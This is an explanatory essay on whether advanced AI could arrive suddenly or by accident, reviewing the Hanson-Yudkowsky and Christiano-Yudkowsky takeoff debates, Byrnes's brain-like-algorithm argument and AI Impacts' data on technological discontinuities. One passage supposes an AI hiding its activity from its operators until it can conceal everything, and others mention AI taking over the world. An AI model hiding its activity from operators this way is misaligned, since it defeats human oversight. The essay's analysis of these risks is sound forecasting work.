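# Could advanced AI arrive suddenly, or by accident?

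## What would it mean for advanced AI to arrive suddenly or by accident?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Takeoff usually means the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, or to AI that transforms the world. People who expect AGI disagree about how long takeoff would last, whether AGI itself would come through steady progress or a single leap, and whether somebody could create it by accident.

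None of these terms is precise. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), defines AGI as AI that can match or beat people at most economically valuable tasks in many different fields. The wording of such definitions greatly affects forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited in the report, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, though many readers would take these for the same event.

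The idea that takeoff might be very quick goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so Good reasoned that this machine could design better ones, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. This loop, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next, is now called recursive self-improvement.

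The modern dispute began in late 2008, when the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this loop in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts and the transcript of a live debate from 2011 ("foom" is slang for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly). Yudkowsky imagined "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team combines some deep insights with published work and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Hanson gave this a small chance, enough to justify some people working on it. He pointed to how earlier upheavals had spread, such as the Industrial Revolution, where Edinburgh gained something from being early but did not take over the world.

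### How soon, how fast, how smooth, how concentrated

Hanson and Yudkowsky were close on some points. Hanson, like Yudkowsky, expected machines to take on more of the world's intelligence within a century, and he did not rule out very rapid change. He argued that economic growth had become at least a hundred times faster on each of three occasions, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and the trend-based forecast that Yudkowsky attacked had the economy doubling every month. In 2011 they debated the narrower question of whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would dominate more of the world than the first farmers or industrialists had.

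How far one project pulls ahead of everyone else is a question about concentration. How soon AGI arrives, how fast things then change, and how smoothly they change are separate questions, and answering one settles little about the others. For example, organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good* includes his forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. Good was wrong about the date, but that doesn't weaken his reasoning about what such a machine would do next.

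Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about AI now expect AGI very soon but don't expect AI to change the physical world for a very long time. This is partly because the people who expect AGI soonest tend to mean something milder by the term. With a lower bar, AGI arrives earlier and the takeoff that follows takes longer.

People often confuse fast progress with discontinuous progress. A discontinuity is a single advance that puts a measure far above its past trend, and a trend can be extremely steep without containing one. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of task that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR (2026) describes the record from 2019 to 2025 as a smooth trend, doubling around every seven months. Six years at that rate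 is a little over ten doublings, or more than thousandfold growth, which is enough to go from three-second tasks to one-hour tasks without a discontinuity.

Whether growth looks smooth also depends on the timescale. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that world output over the last ten thousand years fits a single hyperbolic curve, whose growth rate keeps rising. Yet when the same record is viewed on a scale of millennia, the industrial revolution looks sudden.

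The speed of AI progress affects how concentrated power could become. Suppose one country is six months ahead in AI. If six months of AI progress is worth six months of weapons progress, the lead is ordinary. If it is worth centuries of weapons progress, Cotra thinks the leader could probably impose its will on everyone else. This could happen without a break in the trend of AI progress.

### Before AGI or after it

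"Sudden" can also refer to rapid change either on the way to AGI or after AGI exists. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, treats these as two separate hypotheses. Sudden emergence is an abrupt jump to AGI after years of mostly inconsequential AI systems. Explosive aftermath is very fast change after AGI exists, however gradually AGI arrived. Issawiki's entry *Sudden emergence* describes sudden emergence as a discontinuity to AGI rather than from it, and adds that people who say "hard takeoff" often leave it unclear which they mean.

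A sudden arrival and an explosive aftermath need separate evidence. Good's argument starts from a machine that already surpasses people at everything. If the argument is right, it supports an explosive aftermath, but it has no bearing on how the machine came to exist. Even then, the pace depends on the generation time, which is how long an AI system takes to produce its improved successor. If each successor takes a year of training runs and experiments, there will be no explosion over a weekend, however capable the AI is.

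Suppose somebody showed that a single missing idea separates today's programs from AGI. That would be strong evidence for sudden emergence, but the first AGI might still need a warehouse of chips to match one researcher, and years could pass before it improved on anything. Gradual emergence followed by rapid progress is just as coherent. AI could take over research work task by task for a decade, with no surprises, and then progress could accelerate sharply once people are no longer the bottleneck.

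*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* says most people in the debate accept that AI above the human level in every relevant ability would improve quickly, but disagree about what happens before AI reaches that level. If slightly worse AI can already speed up research slightly, the acceleration starts early and builds. Recursive self-improvement would cause a discontinuity only if it stalls below some threshold of ability and keeps going above it. Yudkowsky thinks something like this is true, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who became the leading advocate of gradual takeoff, thinks it probably isn't.

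### Three ways to measure a takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The research group AI Impacts notes that the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous, so it is hard to know when one begins or ends. Three other measures are meant to reduce this problem.

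One way to measure suddenness is to convert a jump into years of past progress. If a quantity has been doubling every *T* years and a single advance multiplies it by *J*, the advance is worth *T* × log₂ *J* years. On METR's trend, in which time horizons double every seven months, a model that quadrupled the previous best would be worth fourteen months of progress. For a quantity that grows 2 percent a year, the same quadrupling would be worth seventy years. A modest leap in a stagnant field can therefore be a larger discontinuity than an impressive leap in a fast-moving one. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses this scale and concludes that single advances worth more than about ten years of progress are rare in technology. The scale requires a measure with a track record, so it is hard to apply to AGI, because there is no agreed measure of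 general intelligence.

Christiano's test uses the world economy instead. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, whereas an economy growing at 2 percent a year takes thirty-five years to double. A takeoff that Christiano calls slow would therefore astonish people living through it, and would be moderate by Bostrom's definition.

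*A slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates this with an example in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, human output stays at 100, and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 100 to 300, taking the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that year began, AI output was barely over 1 and the total was about 101, so with slight human growth, world output also doubles over those four years. The takeoff therefore counts as slow, even though annual growth across the five years is roughly 2, 7, 20, 50 and 100 percent. If AI output grew much faster than threefold a year, the same economy would fail the test for a slow takeoff without any discontinuity in AI.

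Economic output also lags behind AI's abilities because companies take time to adopt new tools. A laboratory could in principle go from strong AI to superintelligence before the strong AI had been in use long enough to double output. The word "slow" is also a poor fit for Christiano's view because, if weaker AI speeds up progress along the way, AGI arrives earlier than it would if little happened until a sudden jump, other things being equal.

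Cotra measures takeoff speed by how many years of progress in physical technology each calendar year would bring if, in 2028, AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists in those fields. A year of progress here means the average yearly improvement that people have made in batteries, materials, robots, spacecraft and other physical technologies over the past twenty years or so. On the fast view, AI improves itself through software alone for some months while physical technology hardly changes, and then centuries of progress happen within months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the feedback loop also needs automated factories and chip production, so it builds over several years and leaves visible traces in the physical world before AI can fully automate scientists' work. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect no takeoff at all, only somewhat faster research, or research that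 keeps its old pace where it would otherwise have stalled.

This measure seems the most useful of the three for judging what is at stake, because it concerns what AI does in the world and does not require anyone to say how "super" an intelligence is. It is less useful as a warning because, on the fast view, it barely changes until superintelligence already exists. A measure of ability gives earlier notice. Tom Davidson, for example, uses the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

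### What counts as an accident

An accidental breakthrough is an experimental result that goes far beyond what the experimenters aimed for or expected. The phrase covers three different situations.

The purest kind of accident is a result that nobody sought. For example, a team tuning a program that lays out computer chips might find that it can learn any subject they give it. Perhaps more often, people would be looking for the result but get far more of it, or get it far earlier, than they had reason to expect. A company working towards AGI might try a new training method in the hope of a modest gain and find itself a decade ahead of its plan. A third kind is an ability that appears as a side effect of a deliberate project. A company might train a model to write software and find that it is also good at manipulating people. Some side effects are emergent abilities, meaning abilities that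 larger models have, smaller models lack, and nobody predicted from the smaller models.

Whether advanced AI arrives suddenly is a separate question from whether it arrives by accident. The team in Yudkowsky's basement scenario is trying to build AGI, and only the speed of what follows is surprising. Yudkowsky describes natural selection, in contrast, as an accidental process that "basically just started happening one day" in a tidal pool. Its results came slowly. Hanson dates the first cells to 3.8 billion years ago, so natural selection took almost the whole history of life to produce anything that could do mathematics.

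The effect of an accidental discovery in a laboratory depends on what already exists. If there is a hardware overhang, meaning that enough computing power for a much stronger AI already exists and only the method is missing, one lucky idea could take effect almost at once. Otherwise, the discoverers would have the method but lack the computing power to use it. A deeper objection to AI arriving by accident is that an intelligence needs both a suitable substrate, the physical system in which it runs, and a lineage, a chain of earlier forms each building on the last. If that is right, nobody could create one by accident without those earlier forms, although somebody might still discover the last step by accident.

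### Warning and preparation

The speed of takeoff mostly matters because it determines how much time people have to prepare. According to the essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a gradual takeoff lets people test AIs slightly below the human level, see how they respond, and bring governments on board before the stakes are highest. But competition among many companies and states then decides the outcome, and nobody is really in control. A sudden takeoff comes with little warning, so most of the preparation has to be done beforehand. For AI Impacts, the case for planning around some outcomes, such as one party gaining a decisive advantage over all others, therefore depends on how likely a large discontinuity is.

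Gradual change can also be too fast for the institutions that monitor it. Sarma and colleagues warn that yearly assessments would be too slow if transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s, and they call for monitoring that can detect sudden jumps as well as extrapolate trends. They identify how much AI is speeding up AI research as the indicator most relevant to rapid gains.

Accidents also make it hard to know which systems to test. A company trying to build AGI can at least schedule tests for dangerous abilities, including ones it did not train for, but the team with the chip-layout program would have no reason to run any.

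## Why might one missing idea produce a jump?

People who expect sudden emergence have to explain why AI would stay minor until a particular step and become general after it. Most of the argument about this goes back to *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay in which Christiano went through the case for a jump piece by piece and found it unconvincing. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky answers the essay passage by passage, and the two then debate. However, Christiano gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

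### One simple algorithm

If intelligence rests on a single, fairly simple method, that method will take few steps to discover, perhaps only one. If it is also enormously valuable, each step will be worth a great deal, so AI will leap forward on the day somebody finds it.

To support the idea that intelligence is simple, AI Impacts notes that evolution found it relatively quickly, and that the mental moves needed to play the board game Go might be nearly all that a large class of intellectual work requires. The argument gives reason to expect a jump from a new insight only if that insight is still missing. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, may already be the method. In that case, the remaining work would mostly be gathering hardware and making adjustments, which would normally produce steady progress.

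AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps in technology are still rare, so simplicity can't raise the odds of a jump by much. Someone could answer that intelligence is simpler than anything people have invented, but they would need a strong reason to believe that.

The argument also assumes that a simple idea takes effect quickly. The transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, is a counterexample. Researchers introduced it in 2017, and Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* counts five years from then to the transformer's first great commercial success, ChatGPT. Developers spent most of that time scaling it up.

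### Humans and chimpanzees

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split about seven million years ago, after nearly 500 million years of animal evolution. Since then, humans have developed language, mathematics and spacecraft, while chimpanzees have changed little. Brain size doesn't obviously explain the difference. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* points out that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, with unremarkable results, and roughly quadrupled again from chimpanzees to humans. If a small biological change made humans so much more powerful, a small change to an AI's design might do the same for AI.

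The essay also maps those 500 million years onto AI's history since 1955. On that scale, the change from chimpanzee to human takes about a year. The author admits that the comparison is forced.

Yudkowsky emphasises how far human abilities extend beyond what evolution selected for. Natural selection favoured people who could chip hand axes and outwit each other, but the resulting brain could also design a nuclear plant. Evolution works by adding a fairly small number of genes, so he concludes that some modest addition to a chimpanzee's brain must open up a huge number of fields at once.

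Christiano accepts the facts but disputes the inference. He argues that the traits evolution selects for change smoothly, but other traits can change abruptly. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the accumulation of culture, so simple changes that would have made them far better at these things could go unused for millions of years. AI developers do select for useful ability, and would adopt such a change as soon as they found it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* compares evolution to a company that spends years designing brilliant products without a sales department. When it opens one, sales go from nearly nothing to millions overnight, but only because nobody had been paying attention to sales. According to AI Impacts, this argument implies that somebody selecting for human-like success could have produced creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like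 humans but somewhat worse.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo breaks this reply into two claims. He gives 50 percent to the claim that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had been selecting for cultural ability all along, and 30 percent to the claim that people will continually select for whatever makes AI more capable. Christiano's reply depends on both. If the claims were independent, the chance that both hold would be 0.5 × 0.3, or 15 percent. One commenter made this calculation and asked why Ngo had shifted only slightly towards expecting fast takeoff. Ngo answered that an argument this many levels below the original question shouldn't change anyone's view much, because at each level it becomes less certain that people are arguing about the right thing.

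Ngo's doubt about the argument from evolution is that culture may not be worth much until a species is nearly human in other respects. A skill that animals copy correctly 90 percent of the time is lost after ten copyings on average. At 95 percent it lasts for twenty, so a small gain in accuracy doubles how long the skill survives. A breeder who selected for culture might therefore see the same abrupt rise that evolution produced. Another commenter objected that skills differ in difficulty, so the total number of teachable skills could grow smoothly even if each one becomes teachable abruptly. Ngo agreed that the example was inconclusive.

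He worries that developers may spend years looking in the wrong direction, leaving an easy improvement unnoticed while its potential effect grows. This seems the more serious problem for Christiano, because fields do neglect good ideas, but the argument no longer depends on chimpanzees. A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* gave the example of a physics student who later picks up abstract algebra very quickly. The student seems to make a sudden leap in algebra simply because algebra was never the aim. The chimpanzee case would carry over to AI only if developers were aiming at something other than intelligence, and they plainly are not.

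Yudkowsky calls Christiano's reply an argument from ignorance. He argues that although evolution's circumstances were different, it found a small change that produced very broad ability, so such changes exist. That seems right, and it makes a jump in AI possible. But it is weak evidence that AI developers will reach that kind of design before they reach one that is half as general and still useful.

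### Below and above the critical point

In a nuclear pile, an early kind of reactor, a neutron splits an atom, which releases more neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the number of neutrons in the next generation that each neutron produces on average. After *n* generations, *N* neutrons become *N* × *k*ⁿ.

In a nuclear pile, a difference of a fifth of a percent in *k*, the average number of neutrons each neutron produces in the next generation, can determine whether a chain reaction dies out or grows. If *k* is 0.999, a thousand neutrons fall to about 370 after a thousand generations and to effectively none after ten thousand. If *k* is 1.001, they grow to about 2,700 after a thousand generations and about 22 million after ten thousand.

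Yudkowsky uses the first critical nuclear pile to challenge Christiano's claim that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he agrees that a mediocre version will come first but asks how much earlier. The pile, at the University of Chicago, was almost critical an hour before it became critical.

The closest thing to a neutron in AI is an improvement to AI. On this reading, *k* is the number of further improvements of the same size that each improvement leads to by making AI better at AI research. Progress continues without human contributions if *k* is above 1, but dies away if *k* is below 1 unless people keep adding improvements of their own. A system whose *k* rose above 1 while it was still far from general could, in principle, reach AGI by itself.

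The analogy also gives Christiano some support, because a pile with a steady supply of neutrons multiplies them noticeably before it reaches the critical point. Each neutron supplied leads to a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, or 1/(1 − *k*). Applied to AI, each improvement people make would eventually amount to two if *k* were 0.5, ten if it were 0.9, and a hundred if it were 0.99. Researchers would therefore see progress speed up twofold and then tenfold while AI was still below the critical point. They would miss this warning only if *k* jumped from a low value to above 1, or rose too fast for anyone to react.

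Raising *k* above 1 need not cause an explosion either, because the generation time matters as much as *k*. If a generation of neutrons lasts a millisecond, ten thousand generations pass in ten seconds. If a generation of AI takes six months, doubling would take almost 350 years at a *k* of 1.001. A fast takeoff requires a *k* well above 1 or very short generations.

Even Christiano imagines rapid acceleration, with AI making the whole field of AI research twice as fast, then doubling its speed again after perhaps another six months, and again after three. If the intervals kept halving, all the later doublings would fit within a year. The dispute is about whether the earlier, slower doublings will be visible. AI Impacts is sceptical for a more general reason: positive feedback loops are common, and very rarely move fast or far enough to dominate events. It would want specific evidence that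 this loop is exceptional.

### The last missing part

Some things are useless until they are complete. AI Impacts gives the example of half a word processor, which is not much use for writing. If AGI is like this, developers could collect its parts at a steady pace for decades without producing much of use, and then one last part would raise its usefulness from almost nothing to an enormous level.

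Yudkowsky argues that a system with 19 of the 20 critical insights might not have 95 percent of the finished system's ability. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before their Flyer were not just slightly slower aircraft. Similarly, no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin had 95 percent of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

Christiano's main reply is that developers have an incentive to build weaker versions first. Before anyone can train a powerful AI, someone else can train a slightly worse one. Suppose a project raises enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, half the money would probably have bought an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and its owner would have had six months of huge profits, so somebody would have built it. Developers who knew how valuable generality was would also accept a slower, more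 expensive AI to get it early. The first general AI would therefore be well below human level.

Christiano also argues that a crowded, well-funded field leaves few large gains to find. Leaps are easier in fields that have had little investment. Computer Go was such a field until DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, put a large team on it and built AlphaGo. Yudkowsky regards AlphaGo's results as a clear break in the trend. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky overrates the break, and that the jump in spending would account for much of it. In 2021 he put spending on AI research at roughly $10 billion a year and expected it to reach something like trillions before AI transformed the world, so anyone trying to leap ahead would be competing with that much investment.

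AI Impacts argues that it is harder for a new technology to start far ahead on a quality that matters, because people have usually been pursuing that quality by other means. The first aeroplane was already about forty feet wide, with no narrower ones before it, but nobody had been trying to make wide flying machines. AGI, by contrast, would have to beat every existing way of turning resources into profit, so its first version would need to be remarkably good to cause a jump on that measure.

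In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky answers that the premise about slightly worse AI can be true without mattering. Historians can always find some precursor, but it may have come five days earlier instead of five years. Useful precursors may also have little effect on the economy. Regulators can keep capable self-driving cars off the roads, and designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little time if approval takes months. An AI that could hide only 95 percent of its activity from its operators would have good reason to wait until it could hide everything. Ability could therefore rise smoothly while its consequences arrived all at once. Yudkowsky mainly expects the economy to grow by about 5 percent a year until AI abruptly kills everyone.

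Christiano's argument about incentives is strong when a partial system has some use. If a system works only when complete, the argument is much weaker, because no amount of money can buy a slightly worse version that works. The disagreement is therefore about whether general intelligence works only when complete, and the examples of aeroplanes and Bitcoin can't settle that.

Christiano and Yudkowsky do agree that AGI is unlikely to be built by accident. Christiano expects people to see it coming and invest heavily. Yudkowsky, the leading advocate of a jump, expects it to come from a project that is explicitly trying to build it, because he thinks that is rather easier than building it by accident. In his scenario, though, a team trying to build AGI could well get far more than it expected.

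### A brain-like method from a small team

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) combines the one-algorithm and missing-part arguments and reaches a conclusion close to Yudkowsky's, but without relying on recursive self-improvement. Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modelled on the human brain, thinks that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, will never become superintelligent, and that somebody will eventually find a different method that produces superintelligence. He loosely guesses that this will take 5 to 25 years.

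Byrnes cites the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as evidence. He regards it as more or less one learning algorithm, which starts out random and runs across about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers. The design has to fit into the human genome, which is small, and the same design has enabled people to invent farming, science and rockets. Researchers have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of how it works. So there is at least one very powerful way of learning that nobody has yet worked out.

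Byrnes guesses that the method could train a human-level AI from scratch on roughly a single gaming graphics card, using a thousandth of the computing that went into leading LLMs in 2022. He expects superintelligence to take between 0 and 30 person-years of further research after the first results that look impressive. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress in LLMs, the same step takes millions of person-years. Byrnes expects the step to take at most two years, and he doesn't rule out a single training run that goes from impressive results to superintelligence within a week.

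Byrnes expects such a short gap because the two kinds of system learn differently. LLMs imitate human writing, which gives them impressive abilities early on but, in his view, ties them to what people already know. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch. He compares it to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself and needed little more work to go far beyond skilled humans once it had, with a lot of work, reached their level. LLMs also make a new method harder to notice, because it attracts little money or attention until it can do things they can't. A brain-like system might still be a niche research topic shortly before it became superintelligent.

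Byrnes argues that such a method could exist without anyone having found it yet. He concedes that valuable technologies rarely lie undiscovered for years after they become possible, but he offers wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. He challenges gradualists to name a bottleneck that would let a brain-like AI do impressive work but keep it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of effort, and says he can't think of one.

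A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* suggests that early versions of a new method would probably be inefficient, perhaps needing a thousand times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match a top expert. Somebody with a large cluster of chips would run one anyway, and it would be automating big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. Developers would also combine the new method with LLMs, or with imitation, to get useful results sooner. The commenter expects takeoff to last from about six months to a few years, even if LLMs never reach superintelligence.

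The same commenter doubts that a simple core means a short development. A thirty-page guide could explain much of how modern LLMs work, yet developing them took many years of research. AlphaZero is also a less helpful example than it looks. Each tenfold increase in computing moved it up by about two to four standard deviations on the scale of human Go players. At that rate, going from a skilled player (two standard deviations above the median) to a strongly superhuman one (7.5 above) would take roughly 30 to 300 times as much computing. The commenter expects AI in general to gain only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of top humans, so the same improvement would take almost 40,000 times as much.

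Another objection is that evolution works through small changes that each have to be useful, so the brain's method is probably a collection of separate innovations, perhaps twenty. A few might be enough for an AI that was very expensive to run, or about as capable as an unskilled person, and each of the others could take a long time to find. Byrnes answers that a brain-like AI with important parts missing wouldn't outdo LLMs, so nobody would count it as impressive until the work was almost finished. A third commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* adds that people copying a finished design need not follow evolution's order. If you took apart a modern steam engine and copied it piece by piece, the copy might do nothing until you added the last piece. This seems the best defence of the missing-part argument, because engineers, unlike evolution, don't need every intermediate version to work.

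Others question whether the cortex holds any great secret. One commenter cites the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has already uncovered many of its secrets. The commenter also notes that several newer network designs match the transformer without substantially beating it, which suggests that most of the gains come from scale. The argument also depends heavily on Byrnes's low estimate of the computing required, which he defends elsewhere. If the first working version needs a data centre, the small team loses much of its advantage over the large companies.

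### What language models have changed

The success of LLMs has weakened the missing-part argument most. Companies released them while they were obviously incomplete, and people found uses for them anyway. In *paulfchristiano's Shortform*, Christiano suggests measuring how much economic impact general AI has before takeoff begins. He thinks the fast view implies between $10 million and $10 trillion. The low end corresponds to ten people in a basement, and LLMs passed it long ago.

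Coding assistants have also developed much as Christiano predicted in 2021. He expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", and thought the best one at the time, OpenAI's Codex, was still not useful. Yudkowsky thought Codex had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level, and he expected various jumps to follow. METR found that the length of software tasks AI can complete has grown smoothly, which fits Christiano's forecast better.

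The evidence for the one-algorithm argument is mixed. A fairly simple recipe produced very broad ability, which fits Yudkowsky's side of his older debate with Hanson. But that ability developed over years of scaling and refinement. If deep learning is the simple algorithm, researchers have already discovered it, and the discovery didn't cause the jump to AGI that the argument predicts.

The chimpanzee argument gave no reason to expect a long period of AI that was broad, useful and still short of human level. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky already described GPT-3, an LLM from 2020, as having a "weirdly shallow kind of generality", and he accepted that training on huge datasets had opened another route into some fields. But he maintained that somebody could still find a deeper kind of generality. LLMs leave the critical-mass argument largely unaffected, because it depends on how much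 AI speeds up AI research, and LLMs can be very useful while *k* is well below 1.

The record of LLMs also cannot rule out a jump from an undiscovered method, and some people who build LLMs expect such a method to be found. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus quotes Altman, the head of OpenAI, betting that a new architecture will be found that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs, an earlier kind of network used for text.

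Astral Codex Ten estimates the wait for another major advance using a rule of thumb called Lindy's law. Under this rule, the median time until the next event equals the time since the last one, and there is a 25 percent chance that it comes within a third of that time. Transformers are nine years old, so the rule gives a 25 percent chance of something as important within three years. Modern deep learning is sixteen years old, so the rule gives the same chance of an advance that big within about five years. Astral Codex Ten expects a new method to take over where LLMs stop working and progress to continue at the same rate, because laboratories will not risk switching while scaling still works. This is plausible, but the same essay gives a reason to worry about a jump. The transformer's effects arrived gradually because developers had to build up the computing power to use it, and that computing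 power would already be in place for the next idea.

LLMs that can do research on their own may also help find the method that replaces them, and large laboratories can use far more of them in the search than a small team can. Byrnes expected LLMs to remain ordinary research aids, comparable to Google or a programming library. He anticipated the objection that they might do more, and was not sure it mattered. His concern is what happens after the discovery, whoever or whatever makes it.

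## How often has technology jumped, and did accidents cause the jumps?

The human brain and the nuclear pile suggest that a small change can have a huge effect, but two striking cases can't show how often this happens. The history of technology gives a better idea, and the main collection of cases is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group kept extending until 2020.

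### How to size a jump

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* defines the size of a jump as the number of years the same progress would have taken at the past rate, minus the number of years since the previous record.

The first transatlantic telegraph is one of the largest jumps. Until 1858, messages crossed the Atlantic by ship. In the data behind AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*, the fastest ships averaged 10.98 knots in 1841 and 14.15 knots in 1856, a gain of about 0.211 knots a year. The cable then carried a 140-character message at an effective speed of 455 knots. At the earlier rate, gaining the extra 441 knots would have taken about 2,087 years. It took two years from the last record, so the cable reached that speed about 2,085 years ahead of the trend.

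This assumes that ships would have gained the same number of knots each year. If their speed had instead grown by about 1.7 percent each year, the cable would have been only about 200 years ahead of the trend.

The jump was also less useful than it sounds. The cable took more than sixteen hours to transmit a 98-word message from Queen Victoria, and it failed after six weeks. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a ship would still have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. A lasting connection came only in 1866, with a second cable that was another 1,335 years ahead of the trend. The first cable carried a few words an hour and the second carried six to eight words a minute, according to Atlantic Cable's *Cable Signalling Speed and Traffic Capacity*.

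Whether a technology jumped can depend on the choice of trend line. The Great Eastern, a steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts normally fits a straight line or an exponential curve, which puts the ship about 400 years ahead of trend. But the size of British warships had followed a steeper, hyperbolic curve, and on that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere used length instead of weight and put the ship about 40 years ahead, because nobody built a longer one until 1899.

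Sempere found the same problem with the time it takes to travel around the world. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 cut the record by 31 hours. That was only one year ahead of the trend in hours saved, since aircraft had left little time to save, but 27.5 years ahead when measured as a percentage reduction.

### Ten large jumps

AI Impacts looked at 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities, meaning jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. These came from 63 events, and 39 of the 88 jumps were equal to at least a century of progress. Many of these departed from sparse or erratic records, where almost any new point would look surprising, so the researchers also judged which discontinuities were robust, meaning that they clearly broke with an established trend. Only ten events produced a robust discontinuity of at least a century.

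Twelve of the 38 trends (32 percent) had one of these large, robust jumps. The average trend had about a 0.1 percent chance of one in any given year. Though rare, these jumps accounted for about 14 percent of all progress in the average trend. The two AI trends, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, had no discontinuity of even ten years' progress.

AI Impacts mostly chose cases because they looked discontinuous. It gathered about ninety suggestions, partly by offering a bounty, and pursued those that seemed promising and had usable data. The 32 percent figure is therefore closer to an upper limit than to an estimate for technology in general. Even so, Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, because the team kept finding them where it wasn't particularly looking.

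A jump also tends to come with a change of pace. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the highest temperature at which any known material could superconduct, or lose all electrical resistance, had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year. A compound found in 1987 raised the record from 35 to 93 kelvin, equal to 140 years of progress at that rate, and the record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. If AI ever does jump, this pattern suggests that progress would stay fast afterward rather than return to the old trend. Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking.

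Some of the jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' first powered aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909. Had it been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. But aeroplanes didn't have the range until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as liners, so the record for the fastest crossing jumped by the equivalent of 351 years of progress at the earlier rate.

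Intercontinental missiles followed the same pattern in 1957. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to succeed was bound to break the speed record by a huge margin. Grace points out that anyone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted this jump. The lesson for AI is to watch abilities that are improving quickly but aren't yet good enough to matter.

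### A broader sample

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere went through 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list to get a rate that didn't depend on picking promising cases. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably didn't. Twelve of the 50 technologies, or 24 percent, had discontinuities that seemed big to him, including aviation, printing, radar and nuclear weapons. He guessed that a third of those twelve, or four of the 50, would meet AI Impacts' standard for a large, robust jump.

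Sempere's rate is therefore lower than AI Impacts' 32 percent, as one would expect from a sample not selected for jumps, but it is still far from negligible. A researcher from AI Impacts replied that the group had already studied eight of the 50 technologies and found large, robust jumps in three. If the same share of Sempere's twelve big cases proved robust, the rate would be 9 percent.

Sempere relied mostly on Wikipedia articles and his own judgement, and some of his choices are doubtful. For example, he counted the transistor as a big discontinuity because of a type invented in 1959 that made integrated circuits possible. Yet the amount of computing a dollar could buy kept growing at almost the same rate.

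The rate also covers a technology's entire history. The chance of a jump at one particular step, such as the step to AGI, should be much lower unless that step is special in some way. Sempere nonetheless raised his estimate for AI to about 30 percent, at perhaps 2 percent a year if a jump happens at all. He says he didn't derive this in a principled way. One of his reasons was that GPT-3 might have been a discontinuity, but several commenters replied that it had followed existing trends, including a trend in spending.

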